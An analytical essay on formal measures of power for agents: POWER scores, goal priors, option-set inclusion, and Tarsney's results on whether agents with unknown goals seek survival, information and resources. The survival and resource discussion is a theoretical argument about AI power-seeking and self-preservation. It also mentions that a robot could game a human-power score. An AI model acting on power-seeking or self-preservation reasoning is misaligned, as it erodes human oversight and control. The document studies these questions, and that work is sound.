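# Partial orderings of power that hold across most goals

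## What is compared when positions are ranked by power

In decision theory and the study of artificial agents, an agent's power often means its ability to achieve many different goals from its current situation. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with money, which helps with a great many goals, and physical restraint, which makes most goals harder to pursue. Power in this sense is a property of situations, so one can compare two situations by how much power each gives an agent.

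Ranking positions by power matters most when nobody knows what the agent wants. Some researchers worry that a capable AI system would seek power whatever its final goals, since power is useful for nearly all of them. Assessing that worry requires a way to rank situations by power without first naming a goal, a problem Tarsney (2025) addresses in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Some comparisons are easy. For example, a person with savings and a passport has more power than the same person in a cell. But Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes two people who are harder to rank, one wealthy but housebound and the other poor but mobile. Each has an advantage the other lacks, and which of them has more power seems to depend on what one wants to do with it.

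### States, actions and goals

A position is a situation whose power someone wants to judge. Positions come from two mathematical models. The first is the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward). It consists of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

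Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its two states are high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one. When the battery is low, it can also return to its base and recharge. Searching on a low battery might drain it completely, and then somebody has to rescue the robot. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "search when high, recharge when low".

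A goal assigns numbers to outcomes. In a Markov decision process, these numbers are rewards, which the agent collects step by step. Sutton and Barto give the robot 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. Someone else might want the same robot to keep its battery full and not care about cans, but the office, the battery and the available actions would be the same. Measuring power depends on separating the goal from the environment, because it means holding the environment fixed and varying the goal.

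Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step. The choice of γ affects judgments of power because an opportunity many steps away adds a good deal to a position's power when γ is close to 1 and almost nothing when γ is small.

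Tarsney uses the second model, the decision tree. It has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where the branch is chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in a final outcome. Here a position is a node, a strategy corresponds to a policy, and a goal is a utility function, which assigns one number to each final outcome. No utility accumulates along the way, and there is no discounting.

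### Option sets and attainable value

A strategy usually determines only how likely each outcome is, so it yields a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. The option set of a position is the set of all lotteries that strategies can produce from there. Because agents may randomise between strategies, the option set also includes every probabilistic mixture of its lotteries.

In a Markov decision process, the counterpart of a lottery is a pattern of discounted state visits. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, computes this pattern by following the states a policy leads through and weighting each visit at step t by γ to the power t. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot starts on a low battery. If it waits forever, it makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to "low" and none to "high". If it recharges at once and then waits, it makes 1 discounted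 visit to "low" and 9 to "high". The value of a policy is the sum of the discounted visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step on a high battery and 0 on a low one, waiting has a value of 0 and recharging has a value of 9.

Both tallies add up to 10, as does every tally at this discount factor, because the total is always 1/(1 − γ). Oberman multiplies each tally by 1 − γ so that it adds up to 1, and counts the actions taken as well as the states visited. The recharging policy then gives 0.1 to "low" and 0.9 to "high". These weights can be treated as a lottery, so the same terms can describe both models.

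The attainable value of a position, for a given goal, is the highest expected utility in its option set. Blends never raise it, since a blend is worth the average of its parts, which cannot exceed the best part. Attainable value does not depend on the agent's skill, because it is calculated as if the agent will play the rest of the game perfectly for that goal. Tarsney concedes that expected-utility maximisation is a substantive assumption, though it leaves the content of the goal entirely open.

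Other people's responses are harder to account for. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Given how the others would respond, each friend can bring about any outcome with certainty, so all of them have absolute power at the same time. Oberman, who studies people who take advice from an AI system, uses a stricter measure, which is the value a person can still guarantee whatever messages the adviser sends. If the friends could refuse a suggestion, even though they wouldn't, each of them can have total power by the first measure and very little by the second. Either measure is reasonable, but a comparison of two positions has to use the same one for both.

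### Four positions over three outcomes

A small example shows where ranking by power works and where it doesn't. An urn holds one ticket for each of three possible outcomes, A, B and C. Someone will draw a ticket, and the outcome on it will happen. The example compares four positions, which differ in what the agent may do before the draw.

- No control: the agent can only watch. Each outcome has probability 1/3.
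- Veto: the agent removes one ticket of its choice. The other two outcomes have probability 1/2 each.
- Boost: the agent names an outcome and adds two more tickets for it. That outcome now has three tickets out of five, so its probability is 3/5, and the others have 1/5 each.
- Free choice: the agent picks the ticket.

Veto and boost are the three-outcome case of a pair that Tarsney constructs for any number of outcomes, three or more. Tarsney uses these pairs to prove a general impossibility result about rankings of power.

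Now take a goal under which the best outcome is worth 1, the middle outcome m and the worst outcome 0, with m anywhere from 0 to 1. Fixing the two ends doesn't affect the comparison, because stretching or shifting a goal's whole scale changes all four attainable values in the same way and keeps their order. (If a goal makes all three outcomes worth the same, it can't be scaled this way, but all four positions are then worth the same too.) It also doesn't matter whether the best outcome is A, B or C, because the rules of the urn treat the three alike. So m is the only feature of a goal that matters when comparing these positions.

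With no control there is one lottery and nothing to maximise. The attainable value is (1 + m + 0)/3, or (1 + m)/3.

With a veto, the agent has three options. Removing the worst outcome leaves an even draw between 1 and m, worth (1 + m)/2. Removing the middle outcome gives 1/2, and removing the best gives m/2. The first value is never lower than the other two, so the attainable value is (1 + m)/2.

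With a boost, naming the best outcome gives 3/5 × 1 + 1/5 × m + 1/5 × 0, which is 3/5 + m/5. Naming the middle outcome gives 1/5 + 3m/5, which is 2(1 − m)/5 less and so never better. Naming the worst outcome also gives a lower value than naming the best, so the attainable value is 3/5 + m/5.

With free choice the agent takes its best outcome and gets 1.

| Position | Attainable value | m = 0 | m = 1/3 | m = 1/2 | m = 1 |
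|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Veto | (1 + m)/2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Boost | 3/5 + m/5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| No control | (1 + m)/3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Whether veto or boost is worth more depends on m. Subtracting boost's value from veto's gives (1 + m)/2 − (3 + m)/5 = (3m − 1)/10, so veto is worth more when m is above 1/3 and boost is worth more when m is below it. At m = 1/3, both are worth 2/3.

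Tarsney explains the crossing with two kinds of agent. An agent that is easy to please finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best (m close to 1), so it wants protection against the one bad outcome. A veto provides this, since it can reduce any outcome's probability to 0, though it can raise none above 1/2. An agent that is hard to please finds all outcomes but one nearly worthless (m close to 0), so it wants to make that one as likely as possible. A boost suits this agent better, since it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, though it can reduce none below 1/5.

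### Complete rankings, partial orders and ties

One response is to give each position a number and compare the numbers. Turner and colleagues' POWER, for example, averages attainable value over a probability distribution of goals. Such a score gives a complete ranking, in which any two positions either tie or have one above the other. But averaging over goals requires an extra input, the weight on each goal. In the urn example, weight on high values of m favors veto, and weight on low values favors boost.

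The alternative is to rank two positions only when their order is consistent across goals. One position is at least as high as another if its attainable value is at least as high at every m. This relation holds between any position and itself, and it is transitive, meaning that if X is at least as high as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as high as Z. A relation with these two properties is called a preorder. It is strictly a partial order only if distinct positions never tie, but "partial order" is commonly used for both, which causes no problems here.

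A preorder need not be complete, so it can leave some pairs of positions unranked. The definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) apply directly here. If one position is at least as high as another but the reverse is not true, the first is strictly higher. If each is at least as high as the other, they tie. If neither is at least as high as the other, the pair is unranked.

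The ordering of the four positions forms a diamond. Free choice is at the top because it is always worth 1, the highest attainable value. (A veto is worth as much at m = 1 but less at every other m, so free choice still ranks strictly higher.) No control is at the bottom, below veto by (1 + m)/6 and below boost by (4 − 2m)/15, and both gaps are positive at every m. Veto and boost are in the middle, and they are the only pair of the six that the ordering does not rank.

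The sixth pair is not a tie, and a standard argument from the philosophy of value shows why. Joseph Raz's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose that neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong.

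One can check this with arithmetic on the urn. A slightly improved boost gives the named outcome probability 0.62 and the others 0.19 each. Its attainable value is 0.62 + 0.19m, which is more than that of plain boost at every m. If plain boost tied with veto, the improved boost would have to rank strictly above veto. But veto is still worth more for any m above about 0.39, so the improved boost and veto are unranked too, and plain boost and veto are not tied.

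When two positions tie, an agent can choose between them by tossing a coin and lose nothing, whatever its goal. But a coin toss between veto and boost risks no loss only if m is 1/3. An agent with m = 1 loses 0.2 if it gets boost, and an agent with m = 0 loses 0.1 if it gets veto.

Some philosophers doubt that values are ever incommensurable, and attribute apparent cases to vague words or missing knowledge. That dispute doesn't affect the urn example, where every quantity is exact and two positions are "unranked" only because each has the higher attainable value for some m. Someone who can find out the agent's m can use it to rank the two positions. Anyone else has to choose weights for the different values of m, and the ranking depends on those weights.

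A partial order and a score can be compatible, though. Oberman points out that all scores that respect the partial order give the same ranking for the pairs it ranks and can differ only on the pairs it leaves unranked. For example, all sensible scores put free choice above boost, but they can differ on whether veto ranks above boost.

Anyone who compares two positions by power therefore has four questions to answer, and the order matters, because each answer shapes the next.

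1. Which options does each position carry? This covers how to divide up the states or outcomes, how heavily to discount the future, and whether to count what the agent can do given other people's likely behaviour or only what it can guarantee against them.
2. Which goals count? One might admit every possible goal, or only those that someone could plausibly have, and one might or might not weight them.
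3. Which test decides? A demanding test requires agreement from every goal. Weaker tests accept a majority, or allow a few exceptions, or compare ranges of scores.
4. What should happen with the pairs that the test leaves unranked? One can leave them open, find out more about the agent's goal, or add an assumption that settles them, in which case the verdict is only as good as the assumption.

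## Scoring power with one number and a stated prior

An ordering that leaves veto and boost unranked doesn't help someone who has to choose between them. A power score ranks every pair, usually by averaging attainable value over a goal prior (a probability distribution over goals). There are good reasons to choose a prior, even though having to choose one is the obvious objection to this method.

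One practical reason to use a single score is that a learning algorithm needs a quantity to increase. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trained a simulated robot in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. The robot wasn't told where the person wanted to go. Its reward depended only on a score of the person's power, calculated with every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. A partial ordering would be harder to train on, because it leaves some pairs of states unranked and the algorithm has to compare whatever states the robot reaches.

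Another reason comes from economics. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) studied agents who rank option sets, called menus, from which they will choose later. They argued that an agent whose rankings satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if it had coherent beliefs about what it might come to prefer. (Two of their three sets of axioms were too weak, and Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) supplied stronger ones in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space: A Corrigendum*.) So anyone who ranks all option sets consistently already behaves as if they had a weighted list of goals, and they may as well state it so that others can object to it. The argument doesn't apply to someone who declines to rank every pair, because the axioms require a complete ranking.

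### How POWER is built

Turner and colleagues define POWER for a state s of a Markov decision process, a discount factor γ and a goal prior D:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from the prior D, R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s, γ) is the attainable value of s under R, and E is the average over D. The rewards must be bounded so that the average exists.

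The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward just for starting in s, and its actions can only affect rewards from the next step on.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ corrects for the length of the future. The steps after the first have discount weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). That total is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum of later rewards into their weighted average. This average lies between the lowest and highest possible reward, so scores stay bounded as γ approaches 1.

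Turner and colleagues work out three values in a small environment, drawing each state's reward independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

- At a terminal state the agent can never leave, so it gets the same reward at every later step. The average of one uniform draw is 1/2, and so is the state's POWER.
- At a second state the agent can stay where it is, or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It picks the better of two independent draws, which averages 2/3.
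- At a third state the agent can also stay or move to a neighbour, but it can't remain at the neighbour and has to come straight back. If the neighbour pays more, the agent shuttles between the two. It then gets the better reward on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the home reward on the steps between. The odd steps carry a share 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight and the even steps γ/(1 + γ), so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

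The last value depends on the discount factor γ. It is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, and 7/12 (0.583) in the limit as γ goes to 1. It is higher when γ is near 0 because an agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by having to come back afterwards.

POWER can't exceed the highest reward of any state in the environment, averaged over reward functions. It equals that limit if the agent can get to any state in one step and stay there. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. A patient agent with γ = 0.99 therefore loses at most 0.01 POWER by taking a step it can immediately undo.

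But all of this depends on the prior, and Turner and colleagues show how much. Suppose the prior puts all its probability on one reward function, which gives a reward of 1 at the terminal state and 0 everywhere else. The terminal state then has a POWER of 1, the maximum, and the other two states have 0 because the agent can't get from them to the terminal state. The state with the fewest options has moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, even though the agent's options haven't changed.

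Someone who accepts the prior can still misread POWER as a forecast of what the agent will do. Turner and colleagues describe an agent at a fork. One branch leads to a state from which it can reach three end points, and the other to a state from which it can reach only two. For a very patient agent with uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 at the first state and 2/3 at the second. Yet the second branch is optimal with probability 2/3, because for most goals the more powerful state is a detour. POWER is an average over goals, so it depends on how much a state helps with each goal as well as on how many goals it helps with.

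The other misreading is that POWER accounts for the agent's skill. Some policy would have a given person buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that this person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that replaces the best policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually use. In their example there are five end points, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the starting state scores 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that can find its way to only the other three end points, and 5/6 for one that can find all five. Plain POWER is 5/6 for every agent because it assumes the best policy for each goal.

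### Veto and boost under a stated prior

In the urn example, no reward comes before the draw and a single outcome follows it, so the formula needs neither correction. The score is the average attainable value, and the prior needs to cover only m, the value of the middle outcome.

If every m between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average of m is 1/2. Veto is worth (1 + m)/2, which averages 0.75, and boost is worth 3/5 + m/5, which averages 0.70. Free choice scores 1 and no control scores 0.50. The four positions now have a complete ranking, with veto second.

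Only the mean of m affects this result, because the attainable values are linear in m. Veto's lead over boost is (3 × mean − 1)/10. A prior that puts half its weight on m = 0 and half on m = 1 has the same mean as the uniform prior, so it gives the same scores, 0.75 for veto and 0.70 for boost. If three quarters of the weight is on m = 0, the mean falls to 0.25 and boost leads, 0.65 to 0.625.

So veto scores higher than boost exactly when the prior's mean of m is above 1/3. Two people who disagree about veto and boost can trace the disagreement to that single number, and then argue about whether the agents they have in mind are mostly easy or mostly hard to please. I think this is the best argument for scores with stated priors, though it is weaker because not every case is this simple.

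### The scale of a goal is a second weight

In these calculations every goal runs from 0 to 1. The choice of scale is harmless for a single goal, but in a score that averages over many goals, a goal that runs from 0 to 2 counts twice as much as one that runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose we draw the utilities of A, B and C independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and use them without rescaling. On average, the best outcome is then worth 3/4, the middle one 1/2 and the worst 1/4.

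| Position | Each goal rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Raw uniform utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Veto | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Boost | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| No control | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Veto's lead shrinks from 0.05 in the first column to 0.025 in the second. The distribution of m is uniform in both, but the average distance between a goal's best and worst outcomes falls from 1 to 1/2, which halves every gap. The order stays the same, but a designer who ignores differences smaller than 0.03 would prefer veto on the first scale and consider it tied on the second.

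The order can also change if the goals with high stakes differ from the rest. When the prior puts half its weight on m = 0 and half on m = 1, and the hard-to-please goals (m = 0) run from 0 to 3, veto now averages 1.5 on the m = 0 goals and 1 on the m = 1 goals, which gives 1.25 overall. Boost averages 1.8 and 0.8, which gives 1.30, so boost wins. Tripling the scale of the m = 0 goals changes the ranking just as tripling their weight relative to the others would, because a goal's probability and scale enter the average only as a product.

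It is also not enough to specify that utilities are independent and lie between 0 and 1. If each utility is a uniform draw raised to the fourth power, most outcomes have low utility and a few have high utility. The average best, middle and worst utilities are then 0.43, 0.14 and 0.03, and boost scores slightly higher than veto, at 0.291 compared with 0.286.

Economists know this problem from the study of menus. Sadowski (2013) notes that in the model of Dekel and colleagues, and in an earlier one by David Kreps, an observer can't separate an agent's probabilities from its utilities. An agent that cares a lot about keeping an option may think it will probably want that option, or may think this unlikely but would value the option highly if it did. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) separates the two by using data on both how the agent ranks menus and what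 it later picks from them. How often the agent picks an option is evidence about probability, and the size of the utilities must then explain the rest of the menu's appeal. An agent that nobody has built yet has made no such choices to observe.

Rescaling every goal to run from 0 to 1 is a reasonable convention, but it gives a mild preference the same influence as a strong one. It also makes a goal's influence depend on which outcomes are in the model. Suppose a goal assigns 1 to A, 0.5 to B and 0 to C, and someone adds a fourth outcome worth −9. After rescaling, A is worth 1, B 0.95 and C 0.9. The goal then has only a tenth of its former influence on comparisons among A, B and C, even if the fourth outcome has zero probability from every position.

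### A score derived from axioms

One can also try to avoid choosing a prior by listing the properties a score should have and working out which formulas have them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) does this for a score of human power, meant as part of an objective for AI systems. In its model, a goal is a set of states, and a person attains it by reaching any state in the set. Partial success doesn't count, so every goal is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For each goal g, the person's capability C(g) is the discounted probability of attaining g when pursuing it. This probability comes from a model of human behaviour that can include mistakes, so the score need not assume that people act optimally.

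The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on a list and the exponent ζ (zeta) is set to 2. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has a power of log₂ k.

Most of the formula follows from the axioms. Neutrality requires the score to depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. Independence requires that a goal the person can attain equally well from two positions not affect how those positions compare. Under another axiom, adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing. Together with continuity and the condition that more capability always means more power, these axioms imply that the score is an increasing function of a sum to which every goal contributes by the same rule.

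The next axiom, a preference for reliable attainment, requires power to increase when capability moves from a harder goal to an easier one. For example, a choice between two certain outcomes should give more power than a choice between two coin tosses. With an exponent of 2, the certain outcomes contribute 1 + 1 = 2, and the tosses, which involve four outcomes at probability 1/2 each, contribute 4 × 1/4 = 1. An exponent of 1 would make them equal. Another axiom requires the ordering to stay the same when all capabilities shrink by a common factor, which leaves only powers of C(g) with an exponent above 1. The logarithm comes from requiring that power in two unconnected games add up.

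The axioms don't determine the exponent ζ, since both 1.5 and 2 satisfy them. Heitzig and Potham choose 2, a convention that makes the scores symmetric. With k exclusive outcomes as the goals, full control scores log₂ k. If each outcome has probability 1/k whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is exactly the negative of the full-control score only when ζ is 2. In the urn, free choice then scores 1.58 bits and no control scores −1.58.

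Whether this score contains a prior depends partly on how it is described. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write that it has none, because a robot computing it holds no belief about which goal the person has. They also give it a probabilistic reading with a uniform prior over the listed goals. If C(g)^ζ is the chance of success with goal g, the score is the logarithm of the overall chance of success, plus a constant. Both descriptions are correct. Neutrality gives every listed goal the same weight, as a uniform prior does, and independence makes the goals' contributions add up as they do in an average. The axiom about unreachable goals only stops the score from falling as the list gets longer.

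So the list takes the place of a prior. The table below applies the score to the urn with four different lists. It shows the sum of squared capabilities, without discounting. A higher sum always means a higher score.

| Goals on the list | Veto | Boost | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C | 0.75 | 1.08 | Boost |
| A; "B or C" | 1.25 | 1.00 | Veto |
| A; B; C; "A or B" | 1.75 | 1.72 | Veto |
| A; B; C; "A or B"; "A or C"; "B or C" | 3.75 | 3.00 | Veto |

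The first two lists cover the same outcomes, and in each list every outcome satisfies exactly one goal. The second list reverses the ranking only because it doesn't distinguish B from C. A person who wants one particular outcome is a case of m = 0, and a person who is content with either of two outcomes is a case of m = 1. Adding broad goals to the list therefore has the same effect as raising the prior's mean of m.

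The ranking on the third list depends on the exponent. With ζ = 1.1, which the axioms allow, boost is ahead with a sum of 2.49, against 2.40 for veto. Squaring favours veto because it gives more weight to the one goal that a veto can guarantee.

Heitzig and Potham note that the list of goals can distort the score, since some goals have many more variants than others and some are much broader. They suggest making each possible state a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. In the urn example, this gives the first list and puts boost ahead. But someone must still decide which states count as separate, and a modeller who sees no difference between B and C ends up with the second list. They also mention replacing the plain sum with an average over a prior that the system updates as it learns about people's goals, which would make the weights explicit again. The choice of goals matters more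 when a system is maximising the score, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could game it.

### What to report beside a score

A power score is hard to interpret without four things: the set of goals, including how the model divides up outcomes; the weight on each goal; the scale of each goal; and the discount factor. Changing any of the first three can reverse the ranking of veto and boost. The discount factor doesn't matter in the urn, but it does in longer problems, such as the state with the shuttling agent. Scores that don't assume optimal play also need a description of the agent's assumed behaviour, and scores that transform capabilities need the exponent.

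It also helps to state how far the assumptions would have to move to change the ranking. For the urn, a full report takes two sentences: "With three outcomes, every goal rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and m uniform, veto scores 0.75 and boost 0.70. Boost overtakes veto if the mean of m falls below 1/3." A reader who thinks most agents are hard to please can then see that the ranking doesn't apply under their assumptions, which the scores alone would not show. If several priors seem equally defensible, the report can give the range of scores they produce. A designer who bases a penalty on a power score has to make all the same choices.

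## Testing whether one position is at least as good for every goal

The strictest test of power requires one position to be worth at least as much as another under every possible goal. The result doesn't depend on how anyone weights or scales the goals, so the test needs no prior over goals. It still needs a list of outcomes and, in a Markov decision process, a discount factor.

One position is at least as good as another for every goal exactly when its option set contains the other's. We can therefore check containment instead of checking the goals one at a time, which is impossible because there are infinitely many.

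### Why agreement among all goals amounts to inclusion

One half of the equivalence is easy to prove. If every lottery available from position Y is also available from position X, an agent at X can always pick the lottery it would have picked at Y, so X is worth at least as much as Y for every goal.

For the other half, suppose Y offers some lottery q that X doesn't. We need a goal for which q is better than every lottery X offers. With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners give A, B or C for certain. X's option set is a region of that triangle. The region has no dents, because agents can randomise, and it includes its edges. Since q lies outside it, we can draw a straight line with q on one side and the whole region on the other. With more outcomes, the line becomes a flat surface called a separating hyperplane.

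This line is itself a goal. *Support Functions* (Border, 2019) gives the general theorem that for any point q outside a closed convex set, there is a list of numbers p such that p · q is greater than p · x for every x in the set. If x lists the probabilities of the outcomes and p lists their utilities, p · x is expected utility. So if Y offers an option q that X doesn't, an agent at Y can get more under the goal p than any agent at X. Some of the numbers in p may be negative, but rescaling a goal doesn't change the comparison. If X is at least as good as Y for every goal, then X's option set must contain Y's. Oberman uses this equivalence to define a partial order of power before choosing any score.

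Adding mixtures of strategies never raises the highest attainable value, but it can change whether one set contains another. Anyone who starts from a list of strategies should therefore add the mixtures before testing for inclusion.

In Markov decision processes, the test also needs to leave out the current step's reward. Suppose one agent is in a doorway and can stay there or step into a room that locks behind it, while a second agent is already locked in the room. The first agent seems to have more power. But under the goal that gives 1 per step in the room, with γ = 0.9, the locked-in agent gets 10 and the agent in the doorway gets only 9, because it spends the current step outside. If the current step counts, inclusion never ranks two different states, because each is worth more than the other under the goal that rewards only being in that state. Turner and colleagues remove the starting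 state's reward from POWER, and the same correction works here. From the next step on, both agents can get 9 in the room, and only the one in the doorway can do anything else.

### How to check a pair

One can test whether X's option set contains Y's by listing Y's extreme points, the lotteries that aren't mixtures of its other lotteries, and checking whether X can reproduce each one. If it can, it can reproduce their mixtures too. The check must include every extreme point because, as *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, every reward function has an optimal policy at an extreme point, and every extreme point is optimal for some reward function.

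The next step is to check each extreme point q of Y by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. *Is there an efficient way of determining whether a given point q* … (Fukuda, 2004) describes a program that looks for nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and make the weighted average of X's extreme points equal to q. If no such weights exist, a companion program finds a separating hyperplane, which gives a particular goal for which Y is better.

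We can do this by hand in the urn example. Each lottery below lists the probabilities of A, B and C, and swapping letters covers the remaining extreme points.

| Comparison | Lottery to reproduce | Mixture that reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice over veto | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Pick A or B, weight 1/2 each |
| Free choice over boost | (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) | Pick A with weight 3/5, B or C with 1/5 each |
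| Free choice over no control | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Pick A, B or C, weight 1/3 each |
| Veto over no control | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Remove A, B or C, weight 1/3 each |
| Boost over no control | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Boost A, B or C, weight 1/3 each |

All five inclusions hold, and none holds in reverse. For the sixth pair, inclusion fails in both directions. Reproducing a boost of A with vetoes would require a weight of −1/5 on removing A, and the counterexample is the goal that values only A (m = 0). Reproducing the removal of C with boosts would require a weight of −1/2 on boosting C, and the counterexample is the goal that values A and B equally and C not at all (m = 1).

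Larger problems can have too many extreme points to list. A Markov decision process with 10 states and 4 actions in each has 4^10 fixed policies, over a million. One can instead describe an option set by the linear constraints that bound it, but the difficulty of checking inclusion then depends on how both sets are described. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, report that the check is efficient when both sets are given as corners or both as constraints. It is computationally hard in general when the smaller set is given as constraints and the larger as corners, or when both are projections of higher-dimensional sets. For projections, they offer a single linear program that can confirm inclusion but can't refute it.

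### What an agent with unknown goals would choose

Tarsney uses inclusion to predict the choices of a "random agent", an expected-utility maximiser that breaks ties at random and whose goal is drawn from a prior. The results hold for every prior that meets three conditions. The prior must be symmetric, so that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change it. It must also give some probability to every region of possible goals, and zero probability to goals that value all outcomes equally.

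Tarsney shows in Proposition 1 that if one position's option set strictly contains another's, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the position with the larger set. The larger set is never worse, and it contains at least one lottery that the smaller one lacks. By the hyperplane argument, some goal ranks that lottery strictly above everything in the smaller set. Goals close enough to this one do the same, so together they have positive probability. For every other goal, the agent either prefers the larger set or is indifferent, and when indifferent it chooses either position with equal probability.

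"More likely than not" can fall well short of certainty. Suppose we give the no-control position a button that guarantees A. The button helps only if A is worth more than the average of the three outcomes, which has probability 1/2 if the three utilities are independent and uniform. Otherwise the positions with and without the button are equally good, and the agent tosses a coin. It therefore chooses the position with the button 3/4 of the time.

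Proposition 2 derives near-certainty from a stronger relation called interiority. A position ranks above another by interiority if its option set contains the other's whole option set with some room on every side. Because there is room around the best lottery in the smaller set, the agent can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and stay inside the larger set. The larger set is therefore strictly better for every goal that isn't indifferent among all outcomes, and a random agent chooses it with probability 1.

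Four of the five ranked pairs in the urn example meet this condition, and the exception is free choice over veto. A veto can make "A or B" certain, which puts it on the edge of the triangle, and an agent that likes A and B equally gains nothing from having free choice instead of a veto.

The difference affects how much an agent would risk for a better position. Suppose an agent with no control can try to get a boost, but the attempt fails with probability p and leaves the agent with its worst outcome. Trying is worthwhile if (1 − p)(3/5 + m/5) is more than (1 + m)/3. This holds for any p below 4/9 at m = 0 and any p below 1/6 at m = 1, so every such agent would accept any risk below 1/6. An agent with a veto would accept only risks below (1 − m)/2 to gain free choice, and this limit is zero at m = 1.

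### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that these two relations cover several things that people often describe as useful for almost any goal.

Survival is one example. A dead agent can't affect anything, so only one lottery is left to it. If it could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival ranks at least as high as death, and usually higher by interiority. This holds only if an idle living agent affects the world no more than a dead one does, and if the outcomes don't include whether the agent is alive. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to kill itself and can do so immediately. If immediate death counts as a separate outcome, the agent can't get it by surviving.

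Free information fits this test better. Suppose one of two doors leads to outcome A and the other to B, and the agent doesn't know which. Either door gives it an even chance of A or B. If it can find out for free, it can choose A for certain or B for certain, and it can still get the even chance by ignoring what it learned. An agent can always act as it would have without the information, so free information never removes any of its options. Tarsney connects this to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser. But learning usually takes time. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and for that agent any pause to improve its thinking is a loss.

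Money, energy and computing power might expand an option set in every direction, which would give interiority. Tarsney calls this case more tenuous because it assumes that a resource helps with any goal. Gallow adds that choosing among more options takes more deliberation, and that having more options than others can cause resentment. If these drawbacks are part of the outcomes, the richer position no longer offers everything the poorer one did. Inclusion then fails, so the propositions don't apply and aren't contradicted.

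### Whether the results are trivial

Gallow's main complaint is that one can define power so that its usefulness is a tautology. For example, power is useful by definition if it means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up. Free birthday candles are useful too, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will collect them.

Tarsney replies that Gallow was discussing a slightly different definition, which ties power to the agent's own ends, and that an elementary result can still be interesting. The propositions imply that agents may accept losses or take risks to gain a stronger position, and they explain in the same way why survival, information and resources are valuable.

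I think this answers the complaint for interiority but not for inclusion. A free candle slightly enlarges an agent's option set, since the agent can always leave it unused. So Proposition 1 implies that a random agent is more likely than not to take the candle, which is just the kind of prediction Gallow finds uninformative. Proposition 2 applies only to things that help with every goal, so it doesn't apply to candles, which are useless for most goals. Whether it applies to money or computing power is an empirical question.

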